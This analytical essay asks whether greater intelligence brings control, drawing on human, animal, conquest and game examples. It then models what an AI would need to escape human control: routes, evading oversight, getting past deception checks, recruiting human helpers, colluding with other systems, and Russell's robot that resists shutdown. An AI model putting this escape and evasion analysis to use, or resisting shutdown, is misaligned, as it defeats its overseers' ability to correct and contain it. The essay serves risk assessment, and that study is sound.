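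*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author, February 2026) proposes replacing the goal of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. It sorts existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do things or only be able to learn them, and by whether those things are anything at all, anything humans can do, or only what is important. It rejects the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent because that definition calls human abilities general. This objection is to the word "general" and would not change the ten scores Hendrycks and colleagues use.

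Goldfeder and colleagues use the term "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This definition again requires dominance, but in what a system can learn instead of what it can do now. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, which they think avoids the need for an endless list of tests.

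Like other scores, speed of learning can vary between tasks. A system may learn chess in an hour but never learn nursing. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the new tasks to those with "utility" but leave others to define it, so someone still has to choose how much weight each task gets. It is also unclear whether to measure speed in time or in rounds of practice. A program might master a game in ten minutes by playing a million rounds, while a person needs an hour but only 20 rounds. The program takes less time, but the person learns far more from each round.

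Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised systems will beat general ones. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But those problems include ones with no pattern to learn, while real tasks have a lot in common. General-purpose language models produced some of the mathematical results of 2026, which counts against the prediction. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that such models contain specialised parts, but then it is hard to see what result would disprove their prediction.

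Their emphasis on learning is still useful for thinking about control, because a system that lacks an ability but could learn it in an afternoon would be almost as hard to contain as one that already had it.

### Mitchell on high scores and understanding

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that high scores show humanlike understanding. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she gives four main reasons.

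- The model may have seen the questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.
- Small changes can spoil the result. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and several models did dramatically worse.
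- A system can be right for the wrong reason. One program that identified skin cancer from photographs had partly learned to look for a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant growths often included one.
- Tests made for people assume a human test-taker. A lawyer who passes the bar exam has not memorised much of the internet, so the same mark may predict less about a model's work than about a lawyer's.

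Several of these examples come from old models, and the first reason can't explain proofs of previously unproved theorems. The fourth reason is the most likely to hold up as AI improves, because it doesn't depend on a particular weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ tests. The ruler example shows why a good score isn't enough, since that program could mislead a doctor when a patient's photograph had no ruler in it.

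Whether a model "understands" depends partly on what the word means, but Mitchell's examples also support the prediction that performance will fall when the situation changes. Eddy Chen and colleagues could accept that prediction and still call the models intelligent, since people make strange mistakes too. The disagreement becomes factual when someone predicts how much performance will fall and on which tasks.

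The Yale Review essay also describes a more basic alternative, which is to see AI as a cultural technology, like the printing press or the library, rather than as an individual mind. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether AI is more intelligent than humans, just as it makes little sense to ask whether a library is more intelligent than its readers. The comparison works well for a chatbot that answers questions, but less well for an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, because a library doesn't act on its own.

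### Predictions that would separate the two sides

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the future of AI as well as about terminology. LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional" and said that language models will not reach it. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder. His co-founder Shane Legg expects a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, perhaps as early as 2028. That is a lower standard, so LeCun could be right about human-level AI even if Legg's forecast came true.

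Their views on method are closer than the exchange suggests. According to Fortune, both men said at Davos a month later that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. They disagree about how much is missing and how long it will take to find. If a language model started an unfamiliar job and, over several months, became as good at it as a new employee would, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view, whatever anyone called the model.

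LeCun wants researchers to pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, so he seems to accept that machines could eventually surpass people, as Hinton forecasts. But he rejects the inference that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and that inference depends on how more and less capable parties treat each other.

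## Whether the smarter party controls the other among people, animals and game players

If intelligence decided who controls whom, the most intelligent people would run companies and countries. Sweden has unusually good data for checking this, because for decades its military tested the intelligence of almost every man at about 18, before he started a career.

### Chief executives and politicians in Sweden

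In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these tests to the later jobs of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men and graded them on qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

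The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of more than about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of the men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues estimated how well each trait predicted who would become a chief executive. The interview got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%, so an extra centimetre of height was worth about 0.9 IQ points.

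With these weights, more than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company executive. Some may not have wanted the job, since Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think the money wouldn't make up for the pressure and uncertainty for many of the smartest people. But about 18,000 of these men had gone into management, more than 100 for every chief executive of a large company, and 3,610 of them already ran smaller firms. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them were avoiding promotion.

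Ownership also gives people control. Founders and heirs who ran family companies scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than the executives of other companies. An heir can give orders to cleverer managers because his family owns the firm.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests, scored from 1 to 9, to study Swedish politicians. The average man scored 5.1. Unsuccessful candidates for local councils averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Councillors also scored well above their own brothers, which suggests that ability itself helps people win office, not just the advantages of a privileged family.

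Even so, several professions outscored the politicians. The averages below are for men of working age in 2011. The leadership score comes from the psychologists' interview.

| | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
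| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Doctors scored about half a standard deviation higher than the members of parliament who make laws for them, and political scientists outscored the politicians they study.

These gaps are tiny compared with the one Hinton has in mind, so they don't count against his claim about *much* more intelligent parties. But they show that control among people depends on more than the abilities of the two people involved. A brilliant doctor who refuses to pay tax faces courts, police and a public that mostly obeys the law, rather than a single member of parliament. People might be able to control a cleverer AI in the same way, provided their institutions together were still a match for it.

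### Human power over animals

The strongest support for Hinton's generalisation is human control over other species. People breed cattle, train elephants and decide whether gorillas keep their forests, and no animal has comparable power over people.

But people were intelligent long before they had this power. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and human brains reached their modern size long before farmers began keeping sheep and goats about 11,000 years ago. Later generations had more tools and knowledge to build on, and lived in larger groups. An unarmed person alone in a forest with a tiger has most of the intelligence of a modern human but very little control over the tiger.

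Human control is also patchy. Rats still live in nearly every large city after centuries of traps and poison. People can easily kill a rat, but they can't direct rats or stop them from breeding. A much more intelligent party may therefore be able to do great harm to another without having much control over it.

A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues helps to identify which abilities set humans apart. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution someone had demonstrated or working out what a person was trying to do.

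| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

On the physical tasks, the toddlers were no better than the chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which let each child pick up what earlier generations worked out. The comparison may be unfair to the apes, since the experimenters were human and an ape might learn more readily from another ape. Human adults would far outperform apes on physical problems, though much of that lead comes from what other people have taught them.

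If Herrmann and colleagues are right, people dominate other animals largely because of a few social abilities that improve many of their other abilities over time. Toddlers and chimpanzees would have scored equally well on a test of physical reasoning alone, so their scores would not have shown which species would come to control the other.

### Infants and parasites

Many simple organisms also steer the behavior of more intelligent animals. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps*, which have no brain, infect ants and make them climb a plant and bite into it. The ant dies there, and the fungus grows out of its body and scatters spores. Hairworms grow inside crickets and drive them to jump into water, where the worms breed. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that can reproduce sexually only in cats, makes infected rats less afraid of the smell of cats.

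Hinton excluded Covid from his examples because a virus makes no decisions, and he could exclude these parasites for the same reason. That seems fair if the question is who is in charge, but less convincing if it is whether intelligence protects an animal from losing control of its behaviour, which it evidently doesn't. Still, each parasite affects only a few behaviours and evolved over a very long time to fit its host.

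Infants also rely on a few fixed responses. Young cuckoos are a clearer case than Hinton's mother and baby, because their foster parents gain nothing from raising them. A cuckoo that hatches in a reed warbler's nest pushes out the warblers' eggs and begs with a call as rapid as a whole brood's. The warblers keep feeding it even when it is much bigger than they are.

These cases suggest that a weaker party can steer a stronger one by triggering a response that the stronger one can't switch off. Hinton's proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts would need such a response. A warbler can't remove its urge to feed a begging chick, but the response might not last in an AI that could change its own training.

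### Small armies that conquered empires

People have also taken control of others without any known advantage in intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three examples.

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 inhabitants. He took the emperor hostage, was driven out of the city and returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, who helped him to capture it.
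- Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after a civil war. He invited himself to a meeting with the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed him and gave orders through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

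Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the reason. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He argues that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience with similar campaigns. The Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts along the African coast, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met such invaders.

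Commenters on the essay mainly objected that disease could explain the conquests. Smallpox killed a huge share of the people of Mexico and Peru and left their armies without leaders. In Africa, where people had more resistance to European diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war.

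Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, also claims that the conquistadors did not have many failures, which is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The essay therefore shows that such conquests are possible but gives little idea of how often they succeed.

Nobody has evidence that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated, so a gap in intelligence is not necessary for one group to take control of another. Kokotajlo takes this as a warning that an AI might need only a modest lead in a few abilities if it could find human allies. Most of the soldiers who captured the Aztec capital were from Mexico and had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. But the conquerors could do everything an ordinary person can, so their success is weaker evidence about a system with both superhuman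 strengths and serious gaps.

### Rankings that go round in circles

Players can't always be ranked, even when everyone agrees on what winning means. Suppose three commanders each have nine soldiers to spread over three hills, and whoever sends more soldiers to a hill wins it.

| | Hill 1 | Hill 2 | Hill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Carl | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Anna beats Ben on two of the three hills, Ben beats Carl on two of the three, and Carl beats Anna on two of the three, so none of them is the best, just as no move is the best in rock-paper-scissors.

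Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that such circles are common in most games that people enjoy, but mainly at middling levels of skill. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of circles at each level. In the wide middle, many styles of play are good against some opponents and bad against others. Near the narrow upper end, the more skilled player nearly always wins. The spinning top also narrows at the lower end, where players are trying to lose.

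To test this, they studied nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. For most games they created about 1,000 computer players, which differed in how far ahead they searched and in some random choices, and compared every pair. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contains the players needed for a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors that takes all three moves, while in a game with a perfect ranking it takes one player. They then removed the top layer and repeated the process with the rest. The layers were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends, matching the predicted spinning-top shape.

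Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that the circles can be very large. A player can use its early moves as a code to identify itself, then try to win or lose depending on whom it has met. If each player can send n bits of information before the result is settled, the game has a circle of about 2ⁿ strategies. The circle has 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go. Hardly anyone would play this way, so the proof rules out a perfect ranking of all possible strategies but has little bearing on ordinary opponents.

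In Colonel Blotto, the general form of the game with the hills, the layers instead kept growing as skill increased, because a strong player has to keep the opponent guessing among more and more plans. A struggle for control of an AI might partly resemble Blotto, since defenders would have to divide their attention among many possible points of attack. If so, the cleverer side would win less reliably than it does in chess.

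### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

According to Czarnecki and colleagues, the very best Go players should fall into a nearly perfect ranking. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception by attacking KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human.

Wang and colleagues trained another program only to beat KataGo, not to play Go well. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond in any position. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. They then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often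 detected the danger only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched enough positions to be much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The ranking went in a circle, because human amateurs could beat the attacker, the attacker beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat the amateurs.

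A Go expert on the team learned the trick from records of the games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

Czarnecki and colleagues may still be right about typical opponents. Their players were not looking for a particular rival's weaknesses, while Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's, using about 14% as much computing power as its developers had used to train it. Circles may be rare among strong players who meet by chance but easy enough to find for someone who studies one opponent.

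Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. For each repaired program, they trained a new attacker and let the program search 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the ring attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

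The first two repairs worked well against attacks the program had already faced, and made new ones harder to find. One attacker won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of training when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Still, every repaired program lost to some version of the ring attack, which people can easily learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that learns mostly from games against itself may never encounter the strategies that would expose its mistakes.

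A system can be far above human level on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit, which is encouraging for human control of AI. AI developers can also practise on a copy of the system, as these researchers did. But KataGo is superhuman only at Go, and the people who beat it could plan experiments, write software and learn from failure. If "more intelligent" means having a broader range of abilities, the more intelligent party won. KataGo also couldn't learn from its defeats or refuse to play, but a more general system might do both.

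The same lesson applies to people, who also have blind spots. An AI can't practise a million times against a frozen copy of its supervisor, but it may be able to learn from conversations with millions of other people.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

LeCun objects that a smarter agent must also want control. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved in social groups where high status helped their ancestors survive and have children. AI has no such history, so they see no reason for it to want power unless someone builds that desire into it. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are about as clever as chimpanzees but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another.

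The Swedish studies give this some support, since intelligence was a fairly weak predictor of who ended up in charge. But they can't show how much of that was due to a lack of ambition. Also, a person who doesn't want to run a company may still resist being locked up.

The usual reply is based on that difference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It has no instinct to survive or interest in status, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. As in Hinton's argument about sub-goals, an agent could seek control because it helps achieve another goal, without wanting control for its own sake.

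Suppose that if the robot resists human interference, it will certainly deliver the coffee if it wins and certainly won't if it loses. If it would have a 90% chance of delivering the coffee without resisting, resistance improves its odds only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If people want to stop it and it would have only a 20% chance without resisting, its chance of winning need only be above 20%. Greater ability gives an agent more reason to resist because it is more likely to win, but an agent whose goals rarely conflict with people's wishes has little to gain from resisting.

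In a 2019 online debate, LeCun replied to Russell that it would be extremely stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. A designer could, for example, make a robot value obeying a command to stop more than delivering coffee. Russell worries that designers may fail to specify the right safeguards. The two therefore disagree mostly about how hard AI will be to design, and examples from people and animals can't settle that.

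### When greater ability is a disadvantage

Ability can also make an agent's position worse, as Katja Grace argues in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026). In a negotiation, having fewer options can help. A buyer who cannot pay more than $200,000 for a house has a good reason to refuse a higher price, while the seller may hold out for more from a buyer who can afford it.

Grace extends the idea to trust. People trust one another partly because most of them are bad at hiding their feelings, find it hard to break promises and don't suddenly change personality. An AI that could lie smoothly and switch between personalities would be harder to trust, even if it had never deceived anyone. A company might also prefer a human accountant to a more capable AI if it knew the human couldn't hack its accounts.

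This could slow an AI's rise to power, because people would have a reason to give a very capable system less access. But the disadvantage lasts only while the AI needs their agreement, and only if they know what it can do. It might matter most for an AI that needed human allies, as Cortés did. Yet the Spanish later broke their treaties with the people who had helped them defeat the Aztecs, so people sometimes rely on a promise that the other side is able to break.

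## Which abilities an AI would need to escape human control

The conquistadors had to beat only the opponents they met, and a few abilities were enough. Similarly, we can ask whether an AI system could do each of the things that escaping human control would require, rather than whether it is more intelligent than people.

### The argument without the word "intelligence"

In *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, Krakovna points out that many people connect intelligence with consciousness, or dismiss the risks of AI because intelligence has no clear definition. She recommends the word "capabilities" instead. Her version of the argument for AI risk is that the world is on track to build generally capable AI, which is likely to outcompete or overpower people.

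This wording avoids arguments about consciousness, but "generally capable" is nearly as vague as "more intelligent" because it doesn't specify which capabilities matter or how much of each an AI would need. Krakovna expects planning, manipulation, deception and similar abilities to improve together as AI systems grow. If they do, the exact capabilities and levels would matter less. The general factor found in AI test scores gives this some support, but the tests used to find it hardly covered manipulation or deception.

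In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) also lets readers replace the word "intelligent", since by "more intelligent than humans" he means only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He doesn't think it matters that these abilities are separate, because houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. That is true of clear cases, but current AI is not a clear case because it is excellent at some things and seriously deficient at others.

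A more precise version describes what the AI would have to achieve. A **route** is a sequence of steps by which an AI system could come to escape human control. The argument then becomes:

1. Some AI system will be able to complete at least one route against the people and defences it would face.
2. It will have a reason to try and an opportunity to do so.
3. So people will probably lose control of it.

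AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also states the argument so that only one of several possibilities has to hold. For example, an AI might design extremely powerful technology, or first gain that ability by improving itself. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the conditions much as the two premises do. They say the AI must have sufficient capabilities, tend to use them harmfully and operate in a setting that gives it enough access. Hinton was one of the report's senior advisers.

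This version doesn't rank minds, so a shift in the meaning of "more intelligent" can't undermine it. It also avoids the dispute over whether intelligence brings power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asked what would follow if AI were to people as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

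The disadvantage is that Hinton's examples no longer help much. We can't infer from an adult's power over a toddler whether a particular AI could get past a particular company's defences, so the first premise needs separate evidence.

### Four lists of abilities

Several writers have listed the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" for an AI that wanted to take over the world. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

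Carlsmith sets three conditions. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as hacking or military strategy. The second, agentic planning, means making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world. The third, strategic awareness, means that this model covers what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

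AlphaGo shows why all three matter. It plays Go better than any human and plans its moves, but it models only the game, and winning at Go brings little power.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the skills that would make an AI dangerous if its goals conflicted with people's. The *International AI Safety Report* lists seven abilities in a table it describes as incomplete.

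| | Abilities | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 8* | Improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money | Far above the rest of civilisation combined |
| Carlsmith | Some set of tasks that bring power, agentic planning, strategic awareness | Above the best humans on the tasks, about human for strategic awareness |
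| Bengio and colleagues (2025) | Deception, persuasion, programming and hacking, AI research, long-term planning, collusion with other AI systems | No fixed level |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Acting autonomously on plans, deception, inferring what people believe, knowing its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, copying and adapting itself | No agreement among experts |

All four lists include planning and persuasion in some form, if we count persuasion among Carlsmith's examples of tasks that bring power. None includes reading clocks or solving spatial puzzles. AI's best-documented weaknesses, which involve vision, may therefore matter little for control until a system has to operate machines in the physical world.

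The lists also involve different goals. Bostrom's superpowers are for taking over the world, while several of the report's abilities are for escaping the people who run the system. Escaping is probably much easier. City rats, for example, are beyond human control in roughly this sense without having power over people. An AI could therefore escape without any of Bostrom's superpowers, though what it could do next would depend on its other abilities.

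Carlsmith says his conditions are closer to necessary than sufficient for danger, so a system could meet all three and still pose little threat. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that an AI would have to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory. Testing each ability separately could miss an AI's failure to combine them.

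### Human level or better

To escape human control, an AI would have to be better than people only at tasks where it competes against them. At other tasks, it would just have to be good enough to succeed, even if people are better.

To escape human control, an AI would need enough autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, to keep working for as long as its escape route takes. Being able to work longer than that would add little. Ordinary people complete projects that last for months, so human-level autonomy would be enough for many routes, and a short route would require less. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI agents still reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but newer systems can work alone for much longer.

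Until someone notices its plan, an AI needs only a fixed level of planning ability. Carlsmith's standard for strategic awareness is only about human level. The AI should be able to work out, for instance, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. But if a company had noticed the attempt and was responding, the AI would have to plan better or faster than the company's staff and any AI systems helping them.

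How persuasive an AI would need to be depends on whom it has to persuade. Hinton describes an AI that would win any debate, but an AI that needed human help to escape would need the cooperation of only some people. Swindlers get such cooperation without superhuman abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that in a strict hierarchy it may be enough to influence the leaders, and that an AI could also pay people to do things. The AI would need to be more persuasive if several careful people had to agree, or if anyone who refused was likely to report the attempt.

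Deception is the ability most likely to require superhuman skill, because developers can check an AI more thoroughly than anyone can check a human liar. They can examine its internal workings, run it thousands of times in invented situations and use other AI systems to check what it writes. An AI that lied only as well as a person would probably not get past these checks, though it might succeed where nobody was checking.

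Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers use the checks to keep removing the deception they can detect, they may end up with systems that are better at hiding it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes some crude deception. One game-playing AI explained its silence by telling another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Carlsmith requires the AI to beat the best humans at something that brings power. This makes sense because a system with the abilities of one ordinary person would have to contend with whole organisations, including the one that runs its computers. But an AI could also get its advantage from numbers rather than skill. Developers can run many copies of a system at once, and a thousand copies of a competent engineer are more like a company than a person. If its copies worked well together, an AI could therefore have superhuman power without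 being superhuman at any single task.

### The chance of completing a route

Suppose a route has n steps, and let pᵢ be the AI's chance of completing step i. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the whole route is

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An AI with several routes to choose from can take the one with the highest chance, so its overall chance is

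P(escape) = the largest P(route) among all available routes

This is the chance of success if the AI tries. It doesn't include the chance that the AI has a reason to try.

*On Jaggedness* (2026) uses the same kind of product to model how AI contributes to economic output. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one very weak part can ruin the whole even if the other parts are excellent.

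The effect is easy to see with a route of eleven steps.

| | Chance at each step | Average | Chance of completing the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | Ten at 0.99, one at 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Even system | Eleven at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Uneven system with help on its weak step | Ten at 0.99, one at 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The uneven system is better than the even one at ten of the eleven steps and has a higher average, but it is much less likely to complete the route. An index that weights every step equally would therefore rank the two systems in the wrong order for this purpose. The uneven system overtakes the even one once its chance of success at the weak step exceeds about 0.35. If a tool or a human helper raises that chance to 0.9, the uneven system becomes by far the more dangerous of the two.

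The uneven system might also avoid its weak step by taking a detour that requires only things it does well. If the detour makes the route 20 steps long and each step has a 0.99 chance of success, the system has a 0.82 chance of completing the route. The route could have about 170 such steps before it became less likely to succeed than the original plan. A weakness is therefore a reliable protection only if every good route requires the weak ability.

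The formula for the best route assumes that the AI knows its chances of success. A system that overestimated its ability to persuade people might choose a bad route and get caught.

The steps in an escape are rarely independent. If they all depend on the same ability, a system that can do one can probably do the others. In the extreme case, the system either succeeds at every step or fails at every step, so eleven steps with a 0.9 chance each have a 0.9 chance of all succeeding, instead of the 0.31 they would have if they were independent. But a mistake at one step may alert people and make all the later steps harder.

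Repeated attempts can make a large difference too. If the uneven system could try its weak step ten times without consequences, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 0.2 to about 0.89. But if people noticed half of its failures and shut it down whenever they noticed one, its chance would stay below a third however often it tried. Defenders can therefore reduce the risk considerably by noticing failures, even if they can't prevent every attempt.

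An AI's chance of escape also depends on where it is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. The same model might have almost no chance of escape in one job and a substantial chance in another, so a score for the model alone could not show whether people can control it.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for estimating the risk. Those facts seem to include whether the routes share a difficult step, who could help with that step, and how quickly people would notice a failure.

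### Whether gaps in ability protect people

Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI with very uneven abilities arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities. The uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out complicated plans across several fields by itself, so it continues to depend on people. The comparison between the uneven and even systems supports their view, as long as nobody helps the uneven one.

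But people have good commercial reasons to help an AI with what it can't do, because a gap that makes an AI less dangerous usually makes it less useful too. *On Jaggedness* predicts that employers will give each task to whichever does it better, a human or an AI, and will reorganise jobs to suit what AI does well. They might then remove many of the obstacles that kept the AI dependent on people. The AI's dependence on people protects us only if those people would refuse to help with something harmful, and someone who sees only one harmless-looking step may have no reason to refuse.

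Other AI systems could also supply the missing abilities. Bengio and colleagues think that a narrow AI without expert knowledge in areas such as persuasion and hacking could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman in its own field. However, they think several narrow agents with complementary skills might escape if they cooperated. If a second system had a 99% chance of completing the weak step in the example, the pair would complete the route about 90% of the time.

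For the same reason, Carlsmith allows many smaller systems to count as one. He describes four programs that together do a chief executive's planning. One proposes plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one judges whether people would consider them legal and ethical, and one divides them into tasks. The combination pursues higher earnings even though no single program does, so testing each program separately for safety would miss that goal.

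Gaps in an AI's abilities are also a poor guide to how soon it could escape. *On Jaggedness* argues that by the time a very uneven AI reaches human level at its worst task, it will be far above human level on average. It is therefore incautious to wait for the last weakness to disappear before worrying. In the example, one new tool could raise the uneven system's chance of escape from 0.18 to 0.81 in a day. The even system would have to improve at everything to become more dangerous, and increasing its chance of success at every step from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise its chance of escape only from 0.31 to 0.57.

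Morris and colleagues recommend watching an AI's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. They expect dangerously strong abilities to become more likely as the weakest ones generally improve, and note that complex harmful plans usually require several skills. An AI's weaknesses therefore probably protect people at present, but they are a much weaker protection than a defence people control, because a developer may fix them for reasons unrelated to safety.

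### Why one dangerous ability can be enough for misuse

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first very large harms from AI will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else. It compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. Its main examples are of people using AI to cause harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it is less of a direct reply to Morris and colleagues than it sounds. Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence.

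An AI with only one strong ability can be very dangerous when misused, because a person supplies the aim and does whatever the AI can't. Suppose someone who wants to cause harm has a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps but only a 1% chance at the eleventh, which requires expert knowledge. They would complete all eleven about 0.3% of the time. An AI that raised the chance at the last step to 90% would increase that figure to about 31%, even if it couldn't do any of the other steps.

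Loss of control differs from misuse because nobody is directing the AI or able to direct it. The *International AI Safety Report* treats the two as separate kinds of risk, though they can overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI to resist human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free. That would start as misuse, but it would become loss of control if nobody, including that person, could stop the system any longer.

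Transformer probably concedes too much by saying that loss of control requires general intelligence. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't require it. To escape human control, a system has to be good enough at every step of one route, which takes some breadth, but it can be useless at everything else. A system that could plan, hack and deceive but couldn't write a good novel would fail many definitions of general intelligence without being any safer.

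A single exceptional ability might be enough for an AI to escape human control if the AI could use it to gain the other abilities it needs. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and uses that ability to give itself social skills. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggested that plenty of money and a human-level talent for manipulation might also be enough, because the AI could get researchers to improve it.

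How fast this could happen is uncertain. Research takes ideas, experiments and computing power, and a specialist that depends on its developers for the last two can improve itself only when they provide them. But Morris and colleagues note that the work of writing software limits much machine learning research, so a system that is excellent at programming and poor at having new ideas could still help close its own gaps faster, with people supplying the ideas.

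### Control lost through delegation

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important work that they no longer have much control. The passive kind doesn't require hacking, deception or a wish for power. It also doesn't require AI that is smarter than people, because a system can be worth using if it is cheap and fast.

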